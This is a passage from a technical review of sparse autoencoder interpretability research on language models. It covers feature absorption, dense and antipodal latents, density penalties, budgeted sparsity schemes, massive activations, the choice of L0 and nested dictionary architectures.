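| Never off together | 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.25 only |
| Never off together | 0.5 | 1 | −1 only |

Two independent latents satisfy the condition at any angle if neither fires on more than half of all tokens. If each fires on 80% of tokens, they satisfy it only when their directions are at most about 104° apart. If two latents with that density are never off together, only the 104° angle satisfies the condition, so their directions can't be aligned or perpendicular.

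Real activations vary in strength, which makes the condition less strict. If latent 2 never falls below a fifth of its mean while latent 1 is off, the lower limit is −0.8, so the condition excludes only cosines above 0.8. In Dorrell's own example of this kind, the strongly aligned directions are also the ones that become unstable. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on artificial data, varying the angle between the two underlying features. The latents meaningfully mixed the features only at angles where the condition fails.

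### Which features stay separate

Features stay separate if turning one off leaves the range of the others unchanged, even if the features are statistically dependent. Two strongly correlated features can meet this condition if they are sometimes off together and each sometimes fires strongly without the other. Mutually exclusive categories also stay separate if their directions are perpendicular and some tokens belong to none of the categories. If at least half of all tokens belong to none of them, the categories stay separate whatever their directions.

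Nested features, such as "dog" and "labrador", fail the condition. Every labrador is a dog, so whenever a "dog" latent is off, a "labrador" latent is off too. The "labrador" latent's rescaled activation on those tokens is always −1, so the cosine between the two latents' directions must be 1. Two latents with the same direction are effectively one latent, so an optimal dictionary can't contain separate "dog" and "labrador" latents that fire whenever their concepts are present.

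In this case, the loss falls if the dog latent fires slightly less on labradors and a little of its direction is added to the labrador latent. If this change continues until the dog latent no longer fires on labradors at all, the result is absorption. The two latents are then mutually exclusive, which the condition allows. Splitting "dog" into a latent for each breed also makes the latents mutually exclusive, so Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

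Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, calculate how much full absorption reduces the L1 penalty. They assume that the two directions are perpendicular and that the general feature is r times as strong as the specific one whenever both are present. For each unit of the specific feature, the penalty then falls from 1 + r to √(1 + r²). With r = 1, the saving is the same as for the red triangle. With r = 3, the penalty falls from 4 to 3.16, and the labrador latent has a cosine of 0.95 with the dog direction and 0.32 with its original direction. Someone who compared only decoder directions would mistake it for a dog latent, although it fires only on labradors. The calculation compares only two dictionaries, so it shows that absorption gives a lower penalty than keeping the two latents separate, but not that it is the best solution overall.

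Concepts without their own latent can also affect the dictionary. If there is a dog latent but no labrador latent, the labrador direction remains in the reconstruction error. Because labradors appear only when the dog latent is on, an optimal dictionary mixes some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. A missing feature can stay in the error if it varies widely enough while each latent is off. A higher λ makes this easier, because adding the missing feature to a latent then carries a larger penalty.

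### Why wider dictionaries keep subdividing

As with the red triangle, when two latents with different directions fire on the same token, a single combined latent can replace them with a smaller L1 penalty. If the number of latents is unlimited, adding the combined latent therefore always lowers the loss. The loss is lowest with one latent per token, so splitting need not stop at any level that people would recognise as a concept.

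Tokens can share a latent without increasing the training loss only if their activations lie on the same ray from the offset b, meaning that they differ in strength but not in direction. Tokens whose activations are within λ of the offset don't need a latent. The smallest dictionary that reaches the minimum loss therefore needs one latent for each ray. In a test with 30 latents and two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, only four latents were active after training, one for each arm.

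Dorrell also shows that, at a local optimum, a new latent can't lower the loss if every token's reconstruction error has a length of at most λ. For a real GPT-2 small autoencoder with 24,576 latents, Dorrell reports that λ corresponds to about 2.3 on a typical token and that the errors have a standard deviation of about 3 along their largest directions. The errors on some tokens must therefore be longer than 2.3, which suggests that the dictionary is still far from the point where adding latents stops lowering the loss.

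### Why a dense variable gets two latents

Rays also explain the antipodal pairs. If the language model represents a variable along a single line, the only possible decoder directions are up and down that line. When λ is small, the reconstruction is nearly exact, and the activation needed for each token is its distance from the offset b. Training can move b, so the best offset is the median, which minimizes the total distance to all tokens.

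Suppose the variable takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five tokens. With the offset at 0, a single latent can represent all of them with a total activation of 10. With the offset at the median, 2, the total falls to 6, but representing the values takes an antipodal pair, which is two latents pointing in opposite directions, one for the values below 2 and one for the values above 2.

Now suppose the values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4. The median is 0 and no token lies below it, so one latent represents all five values with a total activation of 5. In general, a variable needs one latent if it is off more than half the time and off is its lowest value, and two if it is on more than half the time.

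A cluster of unusually high values does not get a third latent, because that latent would have to point in the same direction as one of the first two and so would not lower the training loss. Dorrell confirmed this by optimising ten latents to represent a single variable, and only two were active at the end.

Because the offset is at the median, neither latent fires on more than half of all tokens. Dorrell notes that this fits the 10% to 50% densities that Sun and colleagues describe. When λ is not negligible, both latents are off on tokens close to the median, so the two densities add up to less than 100%.

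If activations can be negative, one latent can represent both sides of the line, with positive activations above the offset and negative ones below it. The L1 penalty is the same as for the pair because it depends only on the activation's absolute value. The second latent is therefore redundant, which explains why the pairs disappear with activation functions like AbsTopK.

In this model, a variable is "off" when it is at one end of its range, not when it is zero. A variable that equals 0 on 80% of tokens, 1 on 10% and −1 on 10% is inactive most of the time, but its median is in the middle of its range, so it would get an antipodal pair of latents, each with a density of 10%. The theory therefore predicts pairs for any variable with two sides, however rarely it is active. Sun and colleagues found pairs mainly among dense latents, which would make sense if most of the sparse features in these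 language models have only one side.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the condition on the GPT-2 small autoencoder, which other researchers had trained on the input to layer 8 with an L1 penalty, using the web corpus OpenWebText. On 65,024 tokens from that corpus, about 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the two-latent condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs and still no violations.

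Dorrell then applied the same autoencoder, unchanged, to the activations of other layers on the same tokens.

| Layer | Share of variance not reconstructed | Pairs that violate the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (used in training) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Violations become more common further from layer 8, though the trend is much clearer in the earlier layers. At layer 10, the reconstruction is worse than predicting the average activation for every token, yet only three pairs fail. The violations also aren't independent, since 18 of the 22 at layer 6 involve the same latent. At layer 8, this latent fires on 6% to 38% of tokens in the first 40 positions of a text, depending on the position. At layer 6, it fires on every token in those positions, so other latents that fire only early in a text are nested inside it.

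Changing the text has a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent fires on foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires so widely that a latent for "as" and "like" never fires without it. On Python code, a latent for islands and beaches fires only when a latent for stray spaces does, because both respond to indentation.

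The ranking of the datasets depends on the test. French and German passed the tests on larger sets of latents and on reconstruction error, while code failed both. Checking the condition is still a low-compute way to detect that a dictionary doesn't fit the data it's applied to.

The clean result on the training data is weaker evidence for the theory than 77 million pairs might suggest. A latent that fires at constant strength on 0.5% of tokens has a rescaled activation of 199 when it is on, while −cos θ is at most 1, so almost any pair of sparse latents will pass if each sometimes fires without the other. Dorrell points out that a single such token can be enough. If a labrador latent fires without the dog latent on one token out of 65,024, the pair can pass, even though absorption would lower the penalty on all the other tokens with labradors. A useful control would be to run the same test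 on latents with random directions and similar densities. If those also passed, the result would be only weak evidence about the effect of training.

The test also didn't examine the prediction about latents that are never off together, because the data contained no such pair. All the violations in other layers were nested pairs. Testing the prediction would require a dictionary with extremely dense latents. For now, support for the prediction comes from the mathematics and the small artificial datasets.

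### From the ideal dictionary to real autoencoders

Dorrell's results describe an ideal dictionary without an encoder. A standard autoencoder can match it exactly if all the decoder directions are perpendicular, but that allows no more latents than there are dimensions, and real dictionaries are much larger. A standard encoder can also compute the activations of an antipodal pair exactly, although its directions aren't perpendicular, so the one-dimensional result also applies to ordinary autoencoders with an L1 penalty.

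Relying on the L1 penalty is a bigger problem for explaining Sun and colleagues' results, because they also found the pairs in TopK autoencoders, which don't need that penalty. If only the number of active latents counts, a pair no longer has an advantage for the variable with values from 0 to 4, because four tokens need an active latent whether the offset is at 0 or at 2.

A pair of latents can still reconstruct a feature better than a single latent when the number of activations is limited, if most values lie near the middle. Suppose the values are −4, −1, 0, 1 and 4, and latents may fire on only two of the five tokens. With the offset at 0, a pair can reconstruct −4 and 4 exactly, leaving a squared error of 2. A single latent can cover only one end, and its lowest possible error is about 8.7. This suggests that TopK can also produce pairs, though not for the reason in Dorrell's proof.

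The argument about nested features carries over more directly. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce splitting and absorption, proves for two latents that both L1 and TopK favour absorption when the reconstruction is equally good. TopK favours it because absorption uses one active latent where the separate features would use two.

The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be the best one, because they only require that no small change can improve it. We can therefore use them to identify arrangements that should not survive training, but not to predict which of the remaining arrangements training will reach.

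Dorrell's theory is compatible with Sun and colleagues' claim that dense latents are not just by-products of training. Their removal experiment indicates that the density comes from the language model's activations, while the theory assumes a dense variable and explains how the dictionary represents it. The objective can determine how many latents represent the variable and where the offset divides it, and therefore how dense each latent is.

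## Training dense latents away

Some researchers have tried to remove dense latents by changing the training objective. If these latents are artifacts of training, a better objective should remove them without making the autoencoder much worse.

In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders produce latents that fire on many tokens and often seem uninterpretable. They largely eliminated these latents by adding one term to the loss, and they argue that the usual way of scoring dictionaries hides the problem.

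### Scoring firings instead of latents

Researchers usually score a dictionary by having a language model explain each latent in a uniform sample, testing how well the explanations predict the latents' activity, and averaging the results. Dense latents barely affect this average because there are so few of them.

Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme dictionary for N-dimensional activations, in which N meaningless latents do all the reconstruction and every other latent responds to one specific pair of consecutive tokens. Gemma 2 9B, the model they studied, has 3,584 dimensions, and their dictionaries have about 131,000 latents, so the meaningless latents would make up less than 3% of the dictionary and the average score would be excellent.

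They recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent's score s by its density p:

weighted score = (p₁s₁ + … + pₘsₘ) / (p₁ + … + pₘ)

The weighted score averages over firings instead of latents, and its denominator is the mean L0. If the 3,584 meaningless latents fired on every token, at most one firing in 3,585 would come from a token-pair latent, so the weighted score would be very poor.

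The effect is smaller in a more realistic dictionary, such as the earlier example with 16,384 latents, a mean L0 of 82, and 40 latents that each fire on 30% of tokens. If those 40 score 0.1 and the rest score 0.7, the uniform average is 0.70 and the weighted average is 0.61.

The weighted score better reflects what people find when they look up the latents active on a piece of text. But a low score doesn't show that a latent is a product of training. The context-binding latents in Gemma 2 2B would probably score low and get a lot of weight, even if the language model uses their directions.

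### A penalty on frequent latents

The JumpReLU autoencoders in the update normally train with a penalty on L0. Since the mean L0 is the sum of the densities, this penalty doesn't depend on how unevenly the latents fire. Smith and colleagues add a term that depends on the square of each density. With f as the density at which the new term matches the old one, the penalty has this form:

penalty = λ × sum over all latents of (pᵢ + pᵢ²/f)

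If f is 10%, the penalty rises by only 1% for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, but quadruples for one that fires on 30%. Penalising only the squared densities would be simpler, but for a given average density it would minimise the variance of the densities, which would eliminate rare latents along with frequent ones.

The researchers trained autoencoders on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared autoencoders trained with the new penalty to standard JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders. Gated autoencoders compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. The new penalty suppressed the frequent latents and left the rest of the density distribution much the same. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU at the same L0, but compared favourably with TopK and Gated.

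Uniform averages of the interpretability scores showed no clear pattern. On the weighted score, the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU, although Gated autoencoders seemed to do best at low L0. For most dictionaries the weighted score fell as L0 rose, but with the new penalty it began to rise again beyond a certain L0, for reasons the researchers can't explain.

The small loss in reconstruction is the best argument for treating many dense latents as products of training. If they carried information that only dense latents could carry, the penalty should have hurt reconstruction more. However, Smith and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty is an improvement. They did not test these dictionaries extensively on tasks such as steering, and they say that some frequent latents may be legitimate. They also warn that the penalty may split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that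 are just as hard to interpret.

The forum comment mentioned earlier raised a similar worry, which a team member called "pretty plausible". The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc, since no theory explains why the spread of densities should matter. The team answered that a training method can be ad hoc as long as the evaluation measures the right thing. That seems fair in general, but the commenter doubted that automated interpretability scores measure the right thing.

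### A budget for each latent

Another way to control density is to set it in advance. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats sparsity as a fixed number of ones to place in a table with a row for each token and a column for each latent. TopK gives every row the same number of ones. "Mutual Choice" keeps the largest values anywhere in the table, much like BatchTopK, which other researchers developed at about the same time. "Feature Choice" gives each column a set number of ones, so each latent fires on the tokens in the batch where its value is highest. This puts a hard limit on how many tokens each latent fires on, whereas older methods penalized average firing rates.

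Ayonrinde's experiments on GPT-2 small used an average density of 0.8%, so no latent could be dense when all had equal budgets. But unequal budgets did more than 10% better on a measure of how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. This suggests that some of the unevenness in densities comes from the language model, although the comparison covers the whole range of densities, not dense latents in particular.

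Ayonrinde's unequal budgets follow Zipf's law, which approximately describes word frequencies. The budget of the i-th most frequent latent is proportional to 1/(i + 6.8), where 6.8 comes from fitting the densities in an existing autoencoder. In a dictionary of 3,072 latents, the smallest in the study, this formula gives the top latent a density of about 52% and 33 latents a density above 10%, unless a separate cap on the budgets limits them further. So Feature Choice can set the number of dense latents without eliminating them.

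Ayonrinde mainly targeted dead latents. The study reports none in Feature Choice autoencoders with up to 34 million latents, compared with about 65% in an earlier autoencoder of that size. It also reports better reconstruction than TopK at the same sparsity.

Dead latents are largely ruled out, because every latent has a budget of tokens to fire on. With batches of 1,536 tokens, the formula gives even the rarest of 3,072 latents two tokens per batch. A latent for something rarer than that would probably also fire on unrelated tokens. Whether a latent fires also depends on the other tokens in the batch, so Ayonrinde suggests switching to a fixed threshold when analysing a single text.

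BatchTopK is still in use. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compares five training objectives, including BatchTopK but not Feature Choice.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan show that the objective can make a latent look important when its direction is largely arbitrary. Language models produce massive activations, a few extremely large values on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early layers write these values to create attention sinks. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, these activations put roughly 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component.

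An autoencoder can reconstruct this component with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose perpendicular parts cancel. Suppose two latents lie on opposite sides of the component, each at an angle θ to it. To reconstruct a signal of size a, each must fire at strength a/(2 cos θ), which is 2.9a when θ is 80°. At that angle, removing both latents leaves a squared error of a², but removing only one leaves 8.3a², because the other's perpendicular part is no longer canceled. Measured by the error its removal causes, each latent therefore seems about eight times as important as the pair.

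TopK has no penalty on the strength of activations, so both arrangements have the same loss if they reconstruct the signal equally well and stay within the budget. In practice, autoencoders trained from different random seeds find different sets of partly aligned latents. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's predictions worsen when each one is set to zero. For each of the top 50, they then checked whether another run had a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The table shows the percentage that had such a counterpart.

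| Model | Variance along the first component | Whole dictionary (TopK) | Top 50 (TopK) | Top 50 (JumpReLU) | Top 50 (ReLU with L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 46.4% | 6.0% | 32.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 11.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 65.9% | 56.0% | 61.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 58.0% | 80.5% | 76.0% | 97.0% |

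In the models where the first component accounts for at least 93% of the variance, the top 50 fall short of the whole dictionary by 7 to 53 percentage points under TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. With an L1 penalty, they outperform the whole dictionary in every model.

The L1 penalty matters because partly aligned latents must fire more strongly to produce the same signal. At 80°, the two latents have a combined strength of 5.8*a*, while a single aligned latent needs only *a*. Delisle and Tan tested this with a Gated autoencoder for GPT-2, whose usual penalty affects whether latents fire but not the parameters that only set their strength. Adding a penalty on strength raised the share of top-50 latents with a counterpart from 11% to 98% and slightly improved reconstruction. With a weaker penalty, the share still rose to 89% when the penalty updated only the strength parameters, but was 10%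 when it updated only the shared encoder.

This penalty was on strength rather than frequency, and the study isn't mainly about dense latents. As a rough estimate from its figures, latents at least partly aligned with the first component fire on average about 6% of the time in GPT-2, 4% in Pythia-1.4B and 26% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so some of them must be dense in Qwen.

Qwen relies on this component, since replacing it with its average value raises the model's prediction loss from 2.58 to 8.44. But the training objective doesn't determine which latents represent it. Similarly, dense subspaces recur across seeds with different latents within them.

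Two findings limit how far this result supports the case against dense latents. First, the problem in GPT-2 comes mostly from the first token. Leaving that token out of the importance ranking raises the top-50 share from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. Second, the problem doesn't appear in the two Gemma 2 models, which were used for Sun and colleagues' results and the DeepMind penalty. In Gemma 2 2B, Delisle and Tan found two latents that are closely aligned with the first component and recur in every run. These may be the same kind of antipodal pair that Sun and colleagues found in that model.

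Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This treats the dense signal as real but does not use the sparse dictionary to represent it. In the affected models, the change raised the top-50 share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the reconstruction error outside the component by 0.8–33.9% across the models tested. Part of the gain probably comes from freed capacity. In standard autoencoders for three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations were at least partly aligned with the component.

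### Removal or redistribution

The strongest objection to the DeepMind result is that the signal may still be there, spread over many sparser latents, because spreading it lowers the penalty. Suppose a latent that fires on 30% of tokens splits into ten latents with the same decoder direction, each firing on a different tenth of those tokens. L0 and the reconstruction stay the same, but with f at 10% the penalty falls by about two thirds.

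Such a change would be easy to miss in the density distribution. If 40 latents with a density of 30% became 400 with a density of 3%, the new ones would make up only 0.3% of a dictionary of 131,000. The weighted score is more informative because the ten latents that replace each original would together have the same weight. If they were just as hard to explain, the score would not change. The improvement over standard JumpReLU therefore suggests that something became easier to explain, though this could be because narrower latents are easier to describe.

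A better test would be to take a dense latent from a standard dictionary and look for its signal on the same tokens in a dictionary trained with the penalty.

| Measurement | If the signal is gone | If the signal is spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error along the old latent's direction | Rises sharply | Hardly changes |
| Share of tokens on which any latent contributes substantially to that direction | Falls | Stays near the old density |
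| Effect on predictions of removing those contributions together | Small | Similar to removing the old latent |

Even if the signal is now spread across several latents, the new dictionary may be better if the old latent was a noisy mixture of sparse features and the new latents separate them. To distinguish such a separation from an arbitrary split, researchers would need to check whether each new latent has its own meaning and its own effect on the language model.

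Delisle and Tan's experiments include a case of redistribution, although the penalty was on strength. When they added this penalty to TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, the number of latents partly aligned with the first component rose from 65 to 1,307 per run. The signal can't have disappeared, because the component holds about 97% of the variance and the total reconstruction error barely changed. One possible explanation is that adding some of a common direction to more specific latents can lower the L1 penalty, just as using a single latent for "red triangle" does.

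The percentage of these partly aligned latents with a counterpart in another run also rose, from 3% to 72%. Latents that split a dense signal among themselves can therefore be highly reproducible, so agreement between seeds would not show that a penalty had removed the signal.

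## First-letter latents that fail to fire

A general signal can move into more specific latents even without a density penalty. Dorrell's theory predicts this for nested concepts such as "dog" and "labrador". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem "feature absorption" and looked for it in real language models. They tested the first letter of a word because the right answer is always clear.

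### One word that a latent misses

Given a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", Gemma 2 2B usually names the first letter of a new word correctly. Chanin and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the word itself, using only single-token words. They trained linear probes on 80% of these tokens and tested them on the other 20%. Each probe is a simple classifier that learns one direction in activation space separating words with a given first letter from the rest. The probes show that the first letter can be read from the activations, and along which direction.

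For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction is closest to the probe's. They did this for every Gemma Scope residual-stream autoencoder with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. One or two latents per letter usually stood out, but no autoencoder matched the probe's performance. At low L0, the latents had high precision and low recall: they rarely fired on words with the wrong first letter but missed many words with the right one. At high L0, they had low precision and high recall.

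Latent 6510, from a layer 3 autoencoder with an L0 of 59, is a typical example. It looks like a latent for "starts with S", and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", a word that Gemma can spell and the probe classifies correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. To check that Gemma uses this, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 changed this difference by more than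 6 points, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they first took the probe direction out of latent 1085, removing what was left had no significant effect. Gemma therefore gets the information that "short" starts with S from a latent that appears to be about one word.

The strongest examples of latent 6510 are all words that start with S, so inspecting them reveals nothing wrong. Finding the cases where it fails to fire requires a list of words on which it should fire.

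The gaps also matter for controlling a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change Gemma's answer by setting the true letter's latent to zero and turning on the latent for another letter. This worked fairly well on average with the best autoencoders in layers 7 to 9, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since setting a latent to zero does nothing if it is already off, but there could be other causes.

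### What absorption saves

Suppose a parent concept is present on 20% of inputs and a child concept on 5%, always together with the parent. Both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. The dictionary can reconstruct the inputs perfectly by giving each concept its own latent, or by having the child's latent absorb the parent's direction and fire alone on the shared inputs.

| Measure | Kept apart | After absorption |
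|---|---|---|
| Density of the parent latent | 20% | 15% |
| Density of the child latent | 5% | 5% |
| Active latents per input | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| L1 penalty per input | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Inputs on which both fire | 5% | 0% |
| Phi coefficient | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 75% |

Absorption improves every sparsity figure. The two latents also look less redundant, because they never fire together. Only the last row shows that the parent latent has become worse, and computing that row requires knowing where the parent concept is present.

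Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty falls steadily as the child absorbs more of the parent. In their proof, the child's decoder direction can have a length greater than 1, so the penalty in this example falls to 0.20 instead of 0.22.

The DeepMind penalty on frequent latents would strengthen the incentive. In this example, with f at 10%, the penalty falls by a third, from 0.675 to 0.45, while L0 falls by a fifth. If several children together covered more than half of the parent's cases, the parent latent's density would drop below 10% and the latent would no longer count as dense, so a low density can be a sign of gaps.

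Training finds this solution in toy models. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on data made from four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features appeared only with the common one, the common feature's latent stayed off on those inputs, and the rarer feature's latent learned a decoder direction that was the sum of the two features. The other two latents were unaffected.

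Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied between inputs, a single absorbing latent could not reconstruct both features at the right strength. The parent latent fired weakly as a correction, at 0.22 where it would otherwise have fired at 1, and did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption also occurred when the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, with the parent latent firing at only 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

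The researchers found the same pattern with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty, but their test limited the number of active latents in a way that favoured absorption. Ten of the twelve features were each present on 15% of inputs, the parent on 40% and the child on 24%, for an average of 2.14 features per input. The autoencoder could use only two latents per input. Absorption lowers the average number needed to 1.9, which is within that limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether BatchTopK would absorb the parent if it could use enough latents to represent every feature.

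### From one example to a rate

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues follow these steps for each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. They train a classifier on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on, and keep adding latents as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L in one autoencoder, this finds two latents, one for words with a capital L and one for words with a small l.
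2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of the main latents are off. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the score of the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

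The absorption rate is then:

absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe classifies correctly

The first step separates absorption from ordinary splitting. Splitting might produce one latent for "L" and another for "l", which are easy to recognise and together cover the letter. In absorption, a first-letter latent fails to fire on certain words, and nobody would guess these exceptions from its description.

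The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that a wide range of values gives similar results. The cosine threshold is loose, since roughly one random direction in nine would pass it in a space with about 2,300 dimensions, like Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. So the evidence for absorption comes mainly from the effect of removing the latent.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested. These included the Gemma Scope collection, L1 autoencoders trained for the study on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders for Llama. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher for wider and sparser dictionaries, and it varied a lot between letters.

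The metric probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores words where the main latent fires weakly and words where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the letter from the word to the position where it will write the answer, so removing a latent at the word no longer has much effect.

Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing the removal test with a calculation of how much of the probe direction a latent supplies. For a latent with activation z and decoder direction d, an activation vector x and a probe direction p:

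share = z(d · p) / (x · p)

A word counts as at least partly absorbed if the main latents supply very little of the probe direction and one or more other latents supply a lot. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) revised the metric along these lines in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for autoencoders, after finding cases by hand that the original missed. Their version detects partial absorption and absorption by several latents, and it applies to all layers.

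Both versions measure absorption only for first letters, which may be unusually prone to it, because in a dictionary with many single-word latents, each of those latents could absorb the first-letter feature for its word. These rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a latent for a concept like deception would fail to fire when it should, although such failures would matter most for concepts of that kind.

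### What happens when L0 is too low

Absorption requires one concept to be more or less contained in another. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a related failure that requires only that the concepts be correlated and occurs when researchers set L0 too low.

They used artificial data with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, giving a true L0 of 2. Feature 0 tended to appear together with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers then started another autoencoder at this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a component in feature 0's direction. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the component in those latents was negative.

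This happens because a latent can partly make up for another that the budget leaves out. Suppose there is no room for feature 0's latent. The offset can still add the average amount of feature 0, 0.4, to every reconstruction. If feature 0 is present on 60% of the inputs that contain feature 1, adding another 0.2 of feature 0 to latent 1 lowers the average squared error on those inputs from 0.28 to 0.24. If feature 0 is present on only 20% of them, the best amount to add is −0.2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature, because the two topics rarely occur together.

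In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder with an L0 of 11 again learned the right features. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, yet the reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features at the same L0. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

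The damage was also hard to undo. An autoencoder that started with an L0 of 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong features at the end, while one that started at 20 and gradually came down to 11 learned the right features.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it from the dictionary. They subtract the offset from each activation vector and project the result onto every decoder direction. With B inputs and m latents, this gives B × m values. They sort these from largest to smallest and take the one at position n × B, where n is well above any plausible L0 and at most about half of m. In a clean dictionary, most latents are unrelated to a given input, so this value should be close to zero. When latents mix many features, many unrelated inputs project onto them, which raises the value. The best L0 is the one that minimizes it, and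 in the toy model that L0 was 11.

They applied the method to BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The score rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 tasks that require classifying text from a few latents peaked at about the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma, they estimated that the correct L0 is 200 to 250, while most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

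The finding that L0 can be too low is more convincing than the exact figure of about 200. At layer 5 of Gemma, the score curve bent near 200 but had no clear minimum there, and the researchers took the bend as the best L0. Some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed, so a single value may not suit them all. The toy features are also much denser than most latents in a real dictionary. In the larger test, 41 of the 50 features were present on more than 10% of inputs.

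The spelling study is also evidence for lower L0 values. Its cleanest first-letter latents came from autoencoders with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. It used JumpReLU autoencoders and judged one latent per letter, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that the best L0 depends on the concept and on how many latents a classifier may use. A larger L0 does reduce absorption, but it did not eliminate absorption in the Gemma Scope autoencoders.

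### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the input from each of several nested groups of latents, using only the latents in that group. The groups might be the first 1/32 of the dictionary, the first eighth, the first quarter, the first half and the whole. The loss adds up the errors of all the groups.

This penalizes absorption when the parent latent is in a small group and the child latent is not. In the example above, the small group can't represent the child, so its squared error on the shared inputs is 1 even if the parent latent fires. If the parent latent stays off because the child has absorbed it, the error rises to 2. Averaged over all inputs, absorption adds 0.05 to the small group's error.

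Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, and Matryoshka autoencoders did best on absorption. However, they reconstruct somewhat worse at the same L0, because their early latents have to work in the small groups as well as in the full dictionary. They may also mix correlated features, since their smallest group is a narrow dictionary, and Chanin and colleagues had found that autoencoders with too few latents mix such features.

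*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) keeps this layered loss and adds a rule. Each latent outside the first layer has as its parent either a latent in a lower layer or the root of the tree, and can fire only when that parent does. A child latent can't replace its assigned parent, because turning off the parent would also turn off the child. In the example, the pair always averages 0.25 active latents per input. The rule protects only the pairs in the tree, so a latent for "short" under some other parent could still absorb "starts with S".

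Choosing the right parents is therefore important, and Cao and colleagues show that firing patterns alone are a poor guide. One dense latent, aligned with the direction of greatest variance, fires on 20% of tokens and looks like the parent of many unrelated latents only because it fires whenever they do. Another latent responds to times such as "today" and "morning" but also fires weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", which makes a latent for political parties look like its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the decoder directions of both parent and child to point towards the child concept, which they measure with a probe trained to detect when the child latent fires.

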